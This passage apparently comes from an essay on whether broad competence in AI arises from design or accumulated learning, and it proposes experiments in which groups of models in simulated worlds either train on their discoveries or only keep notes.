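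Humans are good evidence that broad competence is physically possible, and that a system can acquire it without an engineer designing each skill. Their example cannot show how often a search will produce such a system. It also cannot show how much of human versatility comes from the brain's design and how much from culture, because the two changed together over human history and nobody can rerun that history with one held fixed.

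Researchers can vary these factors separately in AI. They could run small versions of Byrnes's sealed box, each with a group of models in a simulated world whose rules appear in no human text. Some groups could train on what they discovered and pass it on, while others could only keep notes. If the groups that trained kept making new discoveries long after the others had stopped, continual learning would explain the difference. If both kinds of group stopped early, the models might lack good judgment or the ability to plan useful experiments, and researchers would have to test those separately.
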